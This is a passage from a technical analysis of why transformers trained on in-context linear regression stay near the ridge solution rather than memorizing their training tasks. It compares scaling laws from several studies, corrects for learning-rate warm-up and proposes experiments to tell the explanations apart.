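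Loss of plasticity would mean that a transformer can switch solutions only during a limited period. Carroll and colleagues note that the threshold roughly coincides with the point where the rising critical times meet the general decline in the LLC. The decline may reflect the collapse of internal weights, which could make later changes difficult. The transformers with 182 and 256 tasks are consistent with this, since they begin to leave ridge and then almost stop. But the only evidence is that the timing coincides, and no experiment has shown that collapse prevents memorization. Transformers also switched late in the urn problem, so at least in that setting they had not lost the ability to change.

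The last possibility is that gradient descent does not move the weights to where the posterior moves, which Carroll and colleagues call "non-Bayesian pre-training". This happened in the small autoencoder of Chen and colleagues, where SGD stayed at the pentagon solution even when most of the posterior mass lay around the hexagon. On its own, this does little to explain why the transformer stays at ridge. One possible reason is a barrier in the training loss between ridge and dMMSE. Raventós and colleagues found that small models trained on many tasks lie in the same basin as those trained on unlimited tasks, which is consistent with a barrier further out. They could not test for a barrier because that would require a transformer at dMMSE for the same $M$, which training never produced.

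### Three laws for the end of the general solution

Three studies give apparently conflicting laws for how the end of the general solution depends on $M$.

| | Raventós and colleagues | Wurgaft and colleagues | Cagnetta and Christensen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Linear regression | Urns | Topics (equivalent to urns) |
| Event | The transformer is closest to ridge | The transformer is halfway to the memorizing predictor | Loss on new topics rises as the network specializes |
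| Clock | Training steps | Training steps | Size of the training corpus |
| Growth with $M$ | $M^{0.47}$ | Faster than linear | Linear |

The first two laws describe the turning point and the halfway point of the transformer's departure from ridge regression. If the earlier decomposition also holds on new tasks, the squared distance from ridge is $p^2 G + E$. This distance is lowest at the turning point, when memorization begins to raise $p^2 G$ faster than further learning reduces $E$. The turning point therefore depends partly on how quickly the transformer is still improving as a ridge solver, while the halfway point depends only on $p$. The interval between them can also grow with $M$, so one law cannot be used to predict the other.

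The decomposition may not hold on new tasks with the same $p$. In a network like those of Yan and colleagues, which can both retrieve familiar tasks and infer unfamiliar ones, $p$ could approach 1 on training tasks while the loss on new tasks stays low. The general solution would then last alongside the memorized one, but it would seem to have disappeared if only training tasks were measured.

For each amount of data, Cagnetta and Christensen searched widely over model sizes, learning rates, batch sizes and training lengths. Their linear law therefore indicates how large a corpus must be before specialization becomes possible, but not how many steps gradient descent needs on a stream of new sequences.

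The switching point can grow almost linearly with $M$ when measured in samples but faster than linearly when measured in training steps. When $M$ is large, the averages in the dMMSE formula differ from their Gaussian limits by about $1/\sqrt{M}$, so the loss gap to ridge shrinks roughly as $1/M$. If every sample counts fully and the complexity gap is constant, the LLC formula gives a switching point that grows only slightly faster than $M$. In the three-parameter model with $\alpha = 0.5$, evidence accumulates as the square root of the number of steps, so the same loss gap gives a switching time that grows at least as fast as $M^2$.

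### Training steps during warm-up

Steps are also an uneven measure of training. With the Adam optimizer, the size of a weight update is roughly proportional to the learning rate, which warms up over the first 50,000 steps in Carroll and colleagues' runs, so an early step moves the weights much less than a late one. Every critical time up to $M = 724$ falls within this warm-up.

One correction is to add up the learning rate and express the total as a number of steps at the full rate. The learning rate rises in a straight line during the warm-up, so $t$ actual steps are then equivalent to

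$$\frac{t^2}{100{,}000}$$

full-rate steps.

| Training tasks ($M$) | Critical time (steps) | Equivalent full-rate steps |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | 66 |
| 64 | 9,200 | 846 |
| 128 | 14,700 | 2,161 |
| 256 | 29,700 | 8,821 |

As the number of tasks increases from 16 to 256, the critical time grows about 12-fold in actual steps and 134-fold in full-rate steps. A power law through these two endpoints would have an exponent of 0.88 in actual steps, which is slower than linear growth, and 1.77 in full-rate steps, which is faster.

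The $M^{0.47}$ fit has the same problem. Raventós and colleagues raise the learning rate over the first 250,000 steps. For turning points within that period, the exponent would double to 0.94, which is almost linear, if training were measured by summed learning rate instead of steps. Summed learning rate is also an imperfect measure, because gradients change during training and some of the weights' movement is random. The exponents are therefore a poor basis for choosing between theories unless the runs use the same schedule.

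The correction also affects the undertraining argument. The 150,000-step run is equivalent to 125,000 steps at the full learning rate, so the transformer with 256 tasks starts to diverge from ridge regression after only 7% of its training. Although the warm-up distorts the growth law, most of the training still takes place after the divergence begins.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

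A decisive experiment would use one architecture, with values of $M$ on both sides of its threshold and a short warm-up followed by a constant learning rate. It would measure how far the model's predictions are from those of both ridge and dMMSE, on training tasks and new tasks, since a drift can be missed when only one distance is measured. Three tests would then distinguish the four explanations.

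The first experiment is to train the network to imitate dMMSE directly, using dMMSE's predictions as targets instead of the noisy $y$ values. If the network reaches a lower training loss than ridge, it has enough capacity. Failure would be less conclusive, because the optimizer might not find the solution. If the imitation succeeds, returning the network to ordinary training would show whether dMMSE is stable once reached. The weights could also be used to look for a barrier.

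The second test continues training a transformer that has matched ridge regression for a long time, but on only 64 tasks. If it memorizes them much more slowly than a newly initialized network, it has lost plasticity. The third test extends the original training run to at least 10 times its length.

| Explanation | Imitating dMMSE | Switching to 64 tasks | Much longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
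| Too little capacity | Does not beat ridge | Memorizes at normal speed | Stays near ridge |
| Too little training | Beats ridge | Memorizes at normal speed | Moves to dMMSE |
| Lost ability to change | Beats ridge | Memorizes slowly | Stays near ridge |
| Gradient descent departs from the posterior | Beats ridge | Memorizes at normal speed | Stays near ridge |

The causes may act together, in which case the results would fall between the rows. Training the two-layer transformer with 362, 512 and 724 tasks for ten times as long would take a modest amount of compute, roughly 100 hours on Google's TPU chips, since Carroll and colleagues report 3 to 4 hours per run.
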